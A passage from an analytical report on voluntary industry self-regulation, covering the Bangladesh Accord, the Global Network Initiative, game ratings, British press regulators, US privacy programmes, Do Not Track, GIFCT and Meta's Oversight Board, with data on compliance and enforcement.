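These cases show that the contract had force. But there were only two in five years, among about 200 signatories, and the court kept the brands' names confidential, so customers and investors could not punish them. Arbitration was also costly. An international law firm, Covington (2018), represented the unions, and a local union would have struggled to bring a case like this alone. Later versions of the Accord added an optional, simpler form of arbitration, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*.

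The Accord was binding only until it expired, when any brand could decline to sign again. Most renewed in 2018. But the Bangladeshi government and factory owners had tired of foreign inspectors, and after a factory owner sued, a court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close. The two sides eventually agreed that a local body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, would take over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners hold a third of the seats on its board, and brands and unions hold the rest, so the inspected businesses now share control of the inspectors.

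The brands' own duties remained in a separate contract, the International Accord, which began in September 2021 and extended to Pakistan in 2023. The current version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more. Walmart, Gap and Target did not join it.

The Alliance closed in December 2018. Its members hired a local company to monitor their suppliers, and some continued together in a programme called Nirapon. A lawsuit by a factory owner stopped Nirapon's work in Bangladesh too. Unlike the Accord's signatories, the Alliance's members had no contract with the unions to renew, so they could reduce their commitments without negotiating.

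### The Global Network Initiative

In the mid-2000s, American internet companies faced a scandal over their conduct in China. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court then sentenced to ten years in prison. Google was censoring its Chinese search engine, and Microsoft had shut down a Chinese journalist's blog. Congress called the companies to a hearing in February 2006, and Representative Chris Smith introduced a bill to restrict their cooperation with repressive governments.

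The companies began talks with human rights groups, investors and academics. In 2008, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with these partners. Smith's bill never became law.

The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles* commits companies to protecting users' free expression and privacy when governments demand data or censorship, but not to refusing those demands. Members should obey local law, but where it falls short of international standards, they should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm. In practice, a company might ask for an order in writing, interpret it narrowly, challenge it in court or tell the user. The principles do not cover how companies use people's data for their own purposes.

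The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* gives companies up to six board seats, non-profit groups three, academics two and investors one, plus an independent chair. Important decisions, such as expelling a member or ruling on its compliance, need two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. When all 13 seats are filled, a decision needs nine votes, including at least three from companies. The seven members from outside industry therefore cannot expel a company on their own, and four company members can block an expulsion. If the accused company has a seat and must stand aside, three of the other five company members can block it.

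The same rule protects the companies' critics, because two of the three non-profit members can block a decision that all the companies want, such as weakening the assessments. The rule therefore makes change difficult, which suits whichever side prefers the current arrangements.

**How an assessment works.** A company first reports on itself after a year of membership. After that, an independent assessor examines its policies and some real cases every two or three years:

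1. The company chooses an assessor from GNI's accredited list, negotiates the fee and pays it.
2. The assessor reviews the company's procedures and looks at how it handled particular government demands. Before 2024 every company had eight such cases, but the format now varies with its size and business.
3. A randomly chosen group from GNI's accountability committee discusses the assessor's report with the company and proposes a verdict. Until 2024 only board members could take part.
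4. The board decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice and is getting better at it, which is the test in the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit*.

The board assesses companies on their effort, so a company can pass after handing over data that it should have protected. In the four completed cycles, the board passed every company it assessed. Members must keep the underlying reports confidential, and the public sees only summaries.

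The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that had helped to found GNI, resigned in October 2013. That summer Edward Snowden had revealed how US intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies, which were legally barred from discussing secret orders. In its resignation letter, the group said it no longer felt able to sign joint statements about the security of the companies' products, and doubted that even an independent audit could uncover what the law forced them to hide (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2013). It still credited GNI with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. Three months later GNI announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had all complied with its principles.

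The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in February 2016, when GNI agreed terms for admitting seven telecoms companies. The centre's directors had taken part in GNI's founding talks. *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) complained that the board had retreated from checking whether companies met the standards, and that GNI was trying to do its work on a budget of well under $1 million a year. Both departures weakened GNI's independent voice, while the companies stayed.

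GNI has continued to grow, from 106 members in 2024 to 125 in 2025 (Anjum, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Six members completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecoms company MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The recommendations described in Anjum's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) were mild. GNI advised Zoom to create a senior human rights post and MTN to simplify its guidance for local staff. To comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms, Google used risk procedures that GNI had partly shaped.

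GNI's funding could also create a conflict of interest. Besides collecting dues, it began in 2024 to charge companies for consultations it organises with outside groups, which the *GNI Annual Report 2024* calls a new source of revenue. A company can therefore be GNI's paying client while GNI's board judges other companies, and perhaps that same company.

GNI's newest corporate member, AppLogic Networks (formerly Sandvine), came with a damaged reputation. It joined in November 2026 after a year as an observer (Legorreta, 2026, *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*). In February 2024 the US government had restricted its access to American technology because the Egyptian government had used its equipment to monitor and censor the web. The US lifted the restriction that October after the company promised reforms. GNI membership may help the company keep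 those promises, but it has not yet had its first independent assessment.

### The study of 40 partnerships

The most thorough critique of these partnerships, MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, appeared in July 2020. MSI Integrity had grown out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School in 2010, when campaigners and officials wanted to know whether such partnerships worked. MSI Integrity studied 40 partnerships that set standards in more than one country and affected human rights, including the MSC, the FSC and GNI. The Accord did not qualify because it then covered only Bangladesh.

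The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of rules and invited each partnership to check the data about it. They based their judgments largely on what the partnerships published, reasoning that a body offering assurances to the public should let outsiders test those assurances. MSI Integrity acknowledged that it lacked the means to measure the effects of all 40 on the ground. The study therefore provides strong evidence of how the partnerships were designed but weaker evidence of their effects.

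It found that companies and campaign groups sat together on almost every governing body, but only 13% of the partnerships that disclosed their boards gave seats to the people they were meant to protect, such as farm or factory workers. These people were not a majority on any board. Most of the partnerships did not require surprise inspections, and almost a third gave victims no way to complain. Of the 27 that accepted complaints, only seven published the outcomes. Only five of the 20 oldest partnerships had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years.

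Campaign groups could in theory make up for weak rules by pushing for reform from inside. MSI Integrity argued that slow procedures wear them down, because they have less money and fewer staff than the companies and need company votes for any major change. GNI has such a voting rule.

The study also cited audited factories that had burned down or collapsed. In August 2012 auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard run by one of the 40 partnerships. Three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

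MSI Integrity concluded that partnerships are useful for learning and building trust, but cannot hold companies to account and should not replace laws. It found that 16 of 23 countries' national plans on business and human rights mentioned them, which suggests that governments may have been relying on them for more than learning and trust. Its director, Amelia Evans, said that companies had captured the partnerships and that they were "destined to fail", as quoted in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*. MSI Integrity preferred agreements that workers help to design and can legally enforce, much like the Accord.

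Defenders of the partnerships accepted much of this. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, agreed in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* that the partnerships could not replace regulation, but thought the study had paid too little attention to the differences between them. It also pointed to more than 700 studies of standards and similar schemes, which it said showed benefits such as higher profits for small farmers and more surviving tree cover, though that total does not show how many of the studies found a benefit. ISEAL conceded that standards could do less for human rights, the subject of MSI Integrity's study.

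Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of GNI, argued in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that the partnerships were only meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act. In his view, they should be compared with having no rules, not with an ideal law. That is reasonable for 2008, when no American law governed how internet companies responded to Chinese censors. It is less convincing where a partnership gives governments a reason not to change the law.

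Freeman also named a flaw in each of the four partnerships he had helped run or create. The Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing brands, had no trade unions on its board. The Bangladesh Accord gave unions half the seats on its steering committee and the right to take a brand to arbitration, which they had used twice by the time he wrote.

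## Game ratings, the British press and online privacy, 1991 to 2026

American games publishers, British newspapers and internet companies that trade in personal data all set up their own oversight bodies while legislators were openly threatening to impose them. In each case the threat later receded. Shops and console makers still require the games industry's ratings. The newspapers' regulator has survived but has never fined anyone. Most of the privacy programmes closed or became inactive within about four years of starting.

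### Ratings for video games

In December 1993 two Democratic senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, held a hearing on violent games. One of their examples was *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's spine. The two biggest console makers, Sega and Nintendo, spent part of the hearing attacking each other. Nintendo had made the publisher remove the blood from the Nintendo version, and lost sales to Sega's bloodier one as a result.

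The senators then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry produced its own credible system. Publishers formed a trade association in the spring of 1994, its Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) began work that September, and the bill went no further.

A publisher sends the ESRB a questionnaire and a video of the most extreme material in a game, and trained raters choose a category. M (Mature) means 17 and over, and AO means adults only. Taking part is voluntary, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo do not allow unrated games on their consoles, and the big American chains do not stock them, much as the studios' cinemas once refused films without a seal. Most of these companies also refuse AO games. In 2005 the ESRB learned that *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* contained a hidden sex scene, which players could unlock with a downloaded modification. It changed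 the rating from M to AO, the chains stopped selling the game, and the publisher had to produce a version without the scene.

The ratings therefore bound publishers almost from the start, but they did not yet bind retailers. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies sold violent entertainment to children. The FTC began sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games.

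| Test purchases | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | about 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Six years after the ESRB opened, a child could buy almost any game. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the shops' trade body, conceded in its *FTC Survey* that the first result was an unpleasant surprise and that its members had been doing poorly. Shops then faced several pressures at once. The FTC published results for each large chain by name, and the ESRB set up a retail council whose members had to accept two rounds of test purchases a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported in 2006 that lawmakers cited weak enforcement in shops as a reason to ban sales to minors, and a House bill two years later proposed fines of $5,000.

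The differences between shops suggest that publicity was much of the reason they refused to sell to children. In the 2005–06 round, the FTC found that children succeeded in 35% of attempts to buy M-rated games at national chains and 63% at regional or local shops, which had less reputation to lose. Film and music companies did worse in the same tests. In 2012, the FTC found that 24% of the children could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, 30% an R-rated DVD and 47% a CD with a warning label.

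In 2005 California passed a law setting fines of up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18. The industry sued, and the courts blocked the law before it took effect. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The Court held that games have the same free-speech protection as books, so California needed a compelling reason to restrict them. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relied partly on a report to Congress by the FTC (2009), which had found that shops turned away 80% of underage buyers. He wrote that with the industry's own system working that well, the law would fill only a "modest gap".

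The industry's system had helped persuade judges that a law was unnecessary, and the ruling removed the threat of similar state bans. Yet in the FTC's 2012 survey, a year later, children managed to buy restricted games no more often than in 2010. Checking a teenager's age takes a shop little effort, and a chain that stopped would have angered parents. The survey is thin evidence that standards held, though, because only a year had passed and the FTC's published surveys stop there. Games have since moved from shops to downloads. The console makers still require a rating for these, but Steam, the largest seller of PC games, does not.

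The ESRB has continued to respond to new threats. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill against "loot boxes", paid bundles of random items that critics compare to gambling. In April 2020 the ESRB added a label to games that sell random items, after earlier declining to single them out.

Britain instead gave an industry system legal force. The European games publishers' association launched the Pan European Game Information (PEGI) ratings in 2003. For several years they were advisory in Britain, while the film censors rated the most violent and sexual games under a 1984 law. A 2008 government review by the psychologist Tanya Byron found that parents did not understand the two systems. Parliament chose PEGI, and since July 2012 it has been a crime for a shop to sell a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone under that age, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison. A British body, now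 called the Games Rating Authority, applies PEGI's criteria and can keep a game off sale by refusing to classify it.

This is co-regulation, and Parliament could adopt it because Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment. One weakness is that the law covers only games on disc or cartridge, so the offence applies to fewer sales each year as buyers turn to downloads. For downloads, British parents, like American ones, depend on the rules of the console makers and online shops.

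### The Press Complaints Commission and Leveson

British newspapers had faced threats of legislation for decades before the threat that produced their present regulator. The Political Quarterly describes a series of official inquiries that recommended ever stronger and more independent self-regulation. In 1990 a committee chaired by the lawyer David Calcutt gave the press a last chance to make self-regulation work. The publishers replaced their Press Council with the Press Complaints Commission in 1991.

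Calcutt reviewed the new body two years later and wrote that it was "set up by the industry, financed by the industry, dominated by the industry" (quoted in Ramsay and Barnett, 2021, *IPSO*). He recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government did not create one, and the Commission carried on for another two decades.

The Commission could require a newspaper to print a ruling against it, but it could not fine anyone or demand documents. In 2009 it considered evidence from the *Guardian* that phone hacking at the *News of the World* went beyond the one journalist a court had jailed, and it concluded there was nothing new to find. In January 2011 the owner of the *Daily Express* stopped paying its dues, which took four national titles outside the system. That July the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered 13-year-old. The Prime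 Minister, David Cameron, ordered a public inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson.

Leveson reported in November 2012 that the Commission had handled complaints but had never been a regulator in the usual sense. Serving editors sat on it, the industry controlled its money and its code, it could not investigate properly, and any publisher could leave. He still wanted the press to regulate itself, but through a body with no serving editors on its board. The regulator would be able to investigate on its own initiative, fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover (to a maximum of £1 million) and offer low-cost arbitration to people with a legal claim. An outside body would periodically check that the regulator still met these standards.

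To avoid passing a press law, the main political parties put the scheme into a Royal Charter, a grant from the Crown of the kind that founded the BBC. The Charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which tests regulators against 29 criteria. Joining a recognised regulator was voluntary, but section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to press publishers to join. In an English court the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40 a publisher outside a recognised regulator would usually have paid both sides' costs even if it won. If a newspaper spent £200,000 defeating a libel claim on which the claimant spent £300,000, it would ordinarily recover much of its £200,000. Under section 40 it could have had to pay the whole £500,000.

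### IPSO

Most of the large publishers had already designed an alternative. Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, had put an industry plan to Leveson in July 2012, and Leveson had rejected it. Ramsay and Barnett compared that plan with the rules of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014. Three-quarters of the 84 components they identified went into IPSO, some in weaker form. Late in the drafting, the industry changed the threshold for a standards investigation, which can lead to a fine of up to £1 million, to require failures that were both serious and systemic.

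IPSO has never applied for recognition. Its members include most national papers, but the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the *Independent* handle complaints themselves. The only recognised regulator is Impress, whose members are mostly small and local publishers. Much of its early money came from a family trust of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, and publishers cited this funding as a reason to distrust Impress.

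The Press Recognition Panel (2026) reports in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* that IPSO has never opened a standards investigation or issued a fine. The campaigners Sparkes and Chivers (2026) say the same in *Untrusted and unaccountable*. The Panel and the campaigners both oppose IPSO, but IPSO does not dispute this record.

IPSO and the Panel disagree about what IPSO's complaints figures mean. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026) reports 6,534 complaints for that year. IPSO investigated 555 of them and upheld 53, and another 193 were settled. IPSO says that 68% of investigations ended well for the person complaining, while the Panel puts the share of all complaints at under 4%. Both percentages count the same 246 upheld or settled complaints, but IPSO divides by the 364 investigated complaints that remain after excluding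 191 duplicates, and the Panel divides by every complaint recorded.

Neither percentage shows how well IPSO works. Many people complain about opinions they dislike or publications that IPSO does not cover, so a low share is partly to be expected. A settlement does not establish whether the newspaper broke the rules. The lack of any standards investigation in twelve years is stronger evidence, because IPSO has had at least one obvious candidate.

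That candidate is the *Jewish Chronicle*, a weekly newspaper. IPSO noticed a pattern of upheld complaints there in 2019 and responded with closer monitoring and compulsory training. Early in 2023 its board decided that the paper had improved enough to end the active monitoring. According to Press Gazette, the external reviewer Bill Jeffrey observed that critics took the case as proof that IPSO would never use its "nuclear" option. In September 2024 the paper removed a freelance writer's series of articles about the war in Gaza after Israeli and British press reports that he had fabricated them.

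IPSO's board considered a formal investigation by an outside panel but chose further monitoring. InPublishing's *IPSO statement on editorial practices at the Jewish Chronicle* gives the board's reasons: the newspaper had acted quickly and apologised, it had tightened its checks on freelance writers, its handling of complaints had improved, and IPSO already understood what had gone wrong. Each reason is sensible for a single case, but a publisher can nearly always apologise and promise changes after a scandal, so a board that accepts this as enough will rarely have cause to investigate.

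IPSO has done better at services that newspapers do not mind providing. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* records 538 notices in ten years asking journalists to leave someone alone, and no upheld complaints in 2024 about a newspaper contacting a person after such a notice. National papers must also offer low-cost arbitration. Publishers sign contracts that last several years, so none can leave suddenly as the *Express* did in 2011. However, only IPSO can enforce these contracts, whereas unions could enforce the Bangladesh Accord, and IPSO depends on the publishers for its budget.

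Ministers never brought section 40 into force. Newspapers campaigned against it in their own pages, an advantage that few industries have. Guy Black told the House of Lords that it would "hold a gun to the head" of a free press, according to his website. There was also an objection in principle, because a newspaper that had joined the wrong regulator could have had to pay legal costs even when its story was true. The Conservatives promised repeal in 2017, and the *Media Act 2024* removed the section from 24 July 2024.

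Two months later the publishers agreed to fund IPSO for another five years, whereas the firms in the invented example of ten companies would have dropped it once the threat was gone. IPSO is cheap for publishers, since it has never fined a member. It also helps them under the Online Safety Act 2023, which gives a publisher's articles some protection from removal by social media platforms if the publisher follows a standards code and has a complaints procedure. Choosing IPSO over a recognised regulator no longer exposes publishers to even a theoretical cost in court.

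### The first privacy programmes

In the United States, the threat of online privacy regulation came mainly from the FTC. It could act against a company that broke its own privacy promises, but it had no general power to write privacy rules, so it could either encourage the industry to regulate itself or ask Congress for a law. From 1997 it held workshops on what websites and data brokers did with people's details, and companies responded by setting up a series of new organisations. In *Many Failures*, written for the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, Gellman and Dixon (2011) traced what became of these organisations.

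| Programme | Started | Membership | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group (data brokers) | 1997 | 14 companies | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations, about 30 by 2011 | Little or no activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998 | 244 companies in 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
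| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 companies, then two by 2002 or 2003 | Revived in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | IBM, Ford, AT&T and others | Handed its work to others in 2002 |

In May 2000 the FTC told Congress that these efforts fell "well short" of what consumers wanted, and it voted three to two to ask for a law. The Privacy Leadership Initiative appeared the next month and planned to spend $30–40 million on a campaign to show consumers how to protect their own privacy.

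The pressure did not last. Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's choice for FTC chairman, took over in June 2001 and said in October that the agency would enforce existing laws more strictly instead of seeking new ones. By then, the terrorist attacks of 11 September had made online privacy a lower priority in Congress. Gellman and Dixon conclude that the programmes existed to hold off regulators and faded once regulators stopped paying attention.

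The dates fit that account, but two of the cases are less clear than Gellman and Dixon make them. When the data brokers closed their group, their lawyer, Ron Plesser, said that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 now regulated the information they sold. Gellman and Dixon call this a fig leaf, because the Act was almost two years old and applied to financial institutions, not data brokers. But the FTC's rules under the Act also limited what brokers could do with personal details that came from banks through credit bureaus. The group had sued to overturn the rules and lost in April 2001. Companies had to comply from that July, two months before the group closed. The law had therefore replaced part of the group's code, though it didn't cover the public records that brokers also sold.

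The dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001 may also have contributed to the collapse of the Network Advertising Initiative. The crash bankrupted many internet advertising companies and pushed others into mergers, so the Initiative would have lost members even under a stricter FTC. But it does not explain why the surviving companies stayed out, or why Gellman and Dixon found no sign that the Initiative ever carried out the audits its rules required. The Initiative had also handed enforcement to TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals and was itself a member for a year.

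The Better Business Bureaus' seal programme, BBBOnLine, was the strictest of the programmes. It checked a company's practices before awarding the seal and made members accept a procedure for settling disputes. Only a small fraction of websites joined, and Gellman and Dixon suspect that the requirements put companies off. In 2000 the programme gave way when a company objected to a ruling, and replaced the ruling with a more favourable one.

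A seal that is easier to get can attract less trustworthy companies. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, as rated by a web security service, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Dirtier chemical firms were also more likely to join Responsible Care. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it advertised.

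The industry's interest in self-regulation returned when the FTC took up online advertising again. The Network Advertising Initiative gained members and, in 2008, asked for public comment on its rules for the first time. From 2010 a wider group of trade associations, the Digital Advertising Alliance, put a small blue icon on advertisements that let people opt out of targeting. Advertisers defended this programme as proof that self-regulation could keep up with technology, including at a Senate committee hearing in June 2012 on whether self-regulation was adequate. Gellman and Dixon thought the revived Initiative looked much like the original, but judged that nobody could assess it fairly until regulatory pressure had faded again. Both programmes have outlasted their predecessors, though the pressure never faded to the same degree.

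### Do Not Track

An opt-out through the industry's icon covered only the companies that took part, and it usually disappeared when a user cleared the browser's cookies, the small files in which websites store information. Privacy researchers proposed a simpler method, a browser setting that would tell every website not to track the user. The browser would send the digit 1 with each page request. FTC staff backed the idea in December 2010. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple added the setting to their browsers within months, and Google followed in November 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site.

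The signal had no effect unless websites acted on it. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group to define how websites should respond to it. Browser makers, advertisers, academics and privacy campaigners took part, but they could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Campaigners wanted a site that received the signal to stop collecting data about the person, while advertisers wanted to stop only the targeted advertisements and keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences.

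Microsoft made agreement harder in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers said they would ignore the signal because a default did not express anyone's choice. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in September 2013. The remaining members finished a technical specification, but few websites used it. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, and its final note, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, gives insufficient deployment as the reason.

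By then the threat of a privacy law had led to an actual one in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state's 2018 ballot. He agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed a bill first, which they did in June, a few hours before his deadline. Technology companies had opposed the ballot measure, but they did not block the bill, partly because legislators can amend an ordinary statute more easily than a measure that voters have approved.

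The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020 and lets people tell a business to stop selling their data. State regulations require businesses to accept that request through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control, which works like Do Not Track. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. By the end of 2025 about twenty states had passed general privacy laws, and about a dozen of them required companies to honour such signals. California will require browser makers to offer one as a built-in setting from January 2027.

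## Oversight boards and codes at social media companies, 2017 to 2026

Governments objected to terrorist propaganda online and, after the 2016 elections, to foreign disinformation. Users complained that social media companies deleted too many posts, left up too many and explained too little. Four companies set up a joint body against terrorist content in 2017, and in 2018 Facebook proposed a body to hear appeals against its decisions on posts. Neither body can penalise a company. An EU code on disinformation was also voluntary when it began in 2018, but it now has some legal weight.

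### The counter-terrorism forum

After terrorist attacks in Manchester and London in the spring of 2017, the British and French leaders said they would consider making internet companies legally liable for terrorist material they failed to remove. Within two weeks Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. When one member adds the hash of a video, the others can find copies on their own services, and each company decides for itself whether to remove them.

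In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in a day. That September the member companies of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) agreed to turn it into a separate organisation with its own staff. Companies still run its operating board, while officials and outside experts sit on an advisory committee. Outsiders cannot inspect GIFCT's shared database of flagged content, so they cannot tell how often one company's mistake leads others to block a lawful post.

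The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) did not prevent legislation. Since June 2022, an EU regulation has required online services to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, with fines of up to 4% of global turnover for persistent failure. GIFCT continues as a voluntary body alongside the regulation. Its members still have a practical reason to cooperate, because a video that one company deletes soon reappears on another's service.

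### Facebook's "supreme court"

Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, suggested an independent court for Facebook in January 2018. The company was under attack over Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and soon afterwards over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. That November Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed a body to hear appeals, arguing that the company should not make so many decisions about speech alone. When Facebook published the charter in September 2019, he promised that the rulings would bind even him, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). No single bill prompted the plan, as one had prompted the games industry's ratings. An outside court could also take some of the blame for unpopular decisions.

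The charter allows up to 40 members, who serve three-year terms. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, picked the first four co-chairs, who then chose the next members with the company. The first 20 members, announced in May 2020, included former Danish prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt. A committee of members now picks new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can dismiss members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they vote.

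The trustees of Meta's irrevocable trust may spend its money only on the Oversight Board, as the Board explained when it announced a second contribution in 2022.

**How a case runs.** A dispute over a post goes through these stages:

1. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision appeals to Meta first. If Meta stands by its decision, the user can usually appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
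2. A committee of members selects a few cases, preferring those that affect many people or raise a disputed point of policy.
3. A panel of five members, whose names stay secret, questions Meta, reads public comments and consults experts. At least one panellist comes from the region concerned.
4. The panel tests Meta's decision against the company's own rules and international human rights standards. A majority of the whole Board must approve the draft.
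5. The Board publishes its ruling, normally within 90 days of taking the case. Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post. It should also apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context, where that is feasible.
6. The Board can add recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta must answer these publicly within 60 days, but it may refuse them.

A ruling normally binds the company on only one post, and its recommendations, which could change the rules for billions of users, are advisory.

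### What Meta has carried out

In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Of the 65 decisions, 31 were only short summaries, which the Board issues when Meta admits its mistake after the Board asks about a post. An individual user has almost no chance of a hearing, so the Board's influence depends mainly on its recommendations.

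The Board had made 317 of these by the time of the report, and it tracks what happened to them by asking Meta for proof:

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carried out in full, with published proof | 60 |
| Carried out in part, with published proof | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined | 46 |
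| Left out or reworded in Meta's answer | 26 |

The Oversight Board has published proof that Meta fully implemented about 19% of the Board's recommendations, and fully or partially implemented about a third. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share implemented at about 75%, which is too high because it includes work in progress and work that Meta says it was already doing. Meta's *H2 2024 Bi-Annual Report* gave 80% by counting every recommendation that the company had promised to carry out or was still studying.

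Some of the changes were substantial. Meta began labelling AI-made images and videos in 2024 after the Board criticised its handling of an altered video of President Biden. It also lets people who break a minor rule for the first time complete a short exercise instead of taking a penalty, and nearly 3 million users started one in three months.

Meta's Oversight Board persuaded the company to stop automatically deleting posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose 19.5% after the change. The comparison had no control group, so news from the Middle East may explain part of the rise.

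### The Trump suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It wrote that the company "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a penalty without standards and then referring the case to the Board. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty.

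Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years and let him back in early 2023. The Board had made the company write down a rule, which critics of the arrangement had doubted the Board could do. But the Board could not compel Facebook to answer its questions, and the company declined to answer seven of the 46, including some about whether its own design had spread Trump's posts.

In January 2025, after Trump had returned to the presidency, Meta paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Its own Oversight Board had ruled in the company's favour, but the ruling did not protect Meta from political pressure.

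### Special treatment for prominent users

In the Trump case, the Board asked Facebook about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners an extra review before Facebook removed them. Facebook replied that the programme applied to a small number of decisions. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal*, using documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

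After the leak, Facebook asked the Board for a policy opinion, which the Board published in December 2022 with 32 recommendations. The Board found that the programme served the company's business interests more than human rights. Rule-breaking posts by listed users could stay up while they waited for review, which took more than five days on average. Meta accepted 26 of the recommendations in full or in part, but refused to publicly mark the accounts that received this protection. The case is good evidence that the Board had influence but also that it depended on the company for facts, because a newspaper and a whistleblower had uncovered what the Board had not learned by questioning the company.

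### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme. Users would instead write "Community Notes" that add context to posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, for example by allowing claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. Meta had not asked the Board for an opinion first.

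In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for introducing its new policy "hastily" and for publishing no assessment of the effects on human rights, but it upheld Meta's decision to leave up two disputed videos about transgender people. Meta kept the changes. Later that year it asked the Board which factors to weigh in choosing countries for the expansion of Community Notes abroad, according to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). By then the company had already decided in principle to expand the programme.

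In September 2026 Meta was planning to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board saw advantages for free expression but warned of the risks of giving up independent fact-checkers, the German finance site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta* (2026).

### Money and standing in 2026

Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The Board's annual report describes the 2024 pledge as a $30 million contribution that would fund the Board through 2027, but Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) puts it at at least $30 million a year for three years.

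In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's budget significantly and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases. The two sides were also discussing a separation in which the Board's trust would create a new body to work for other platforms.

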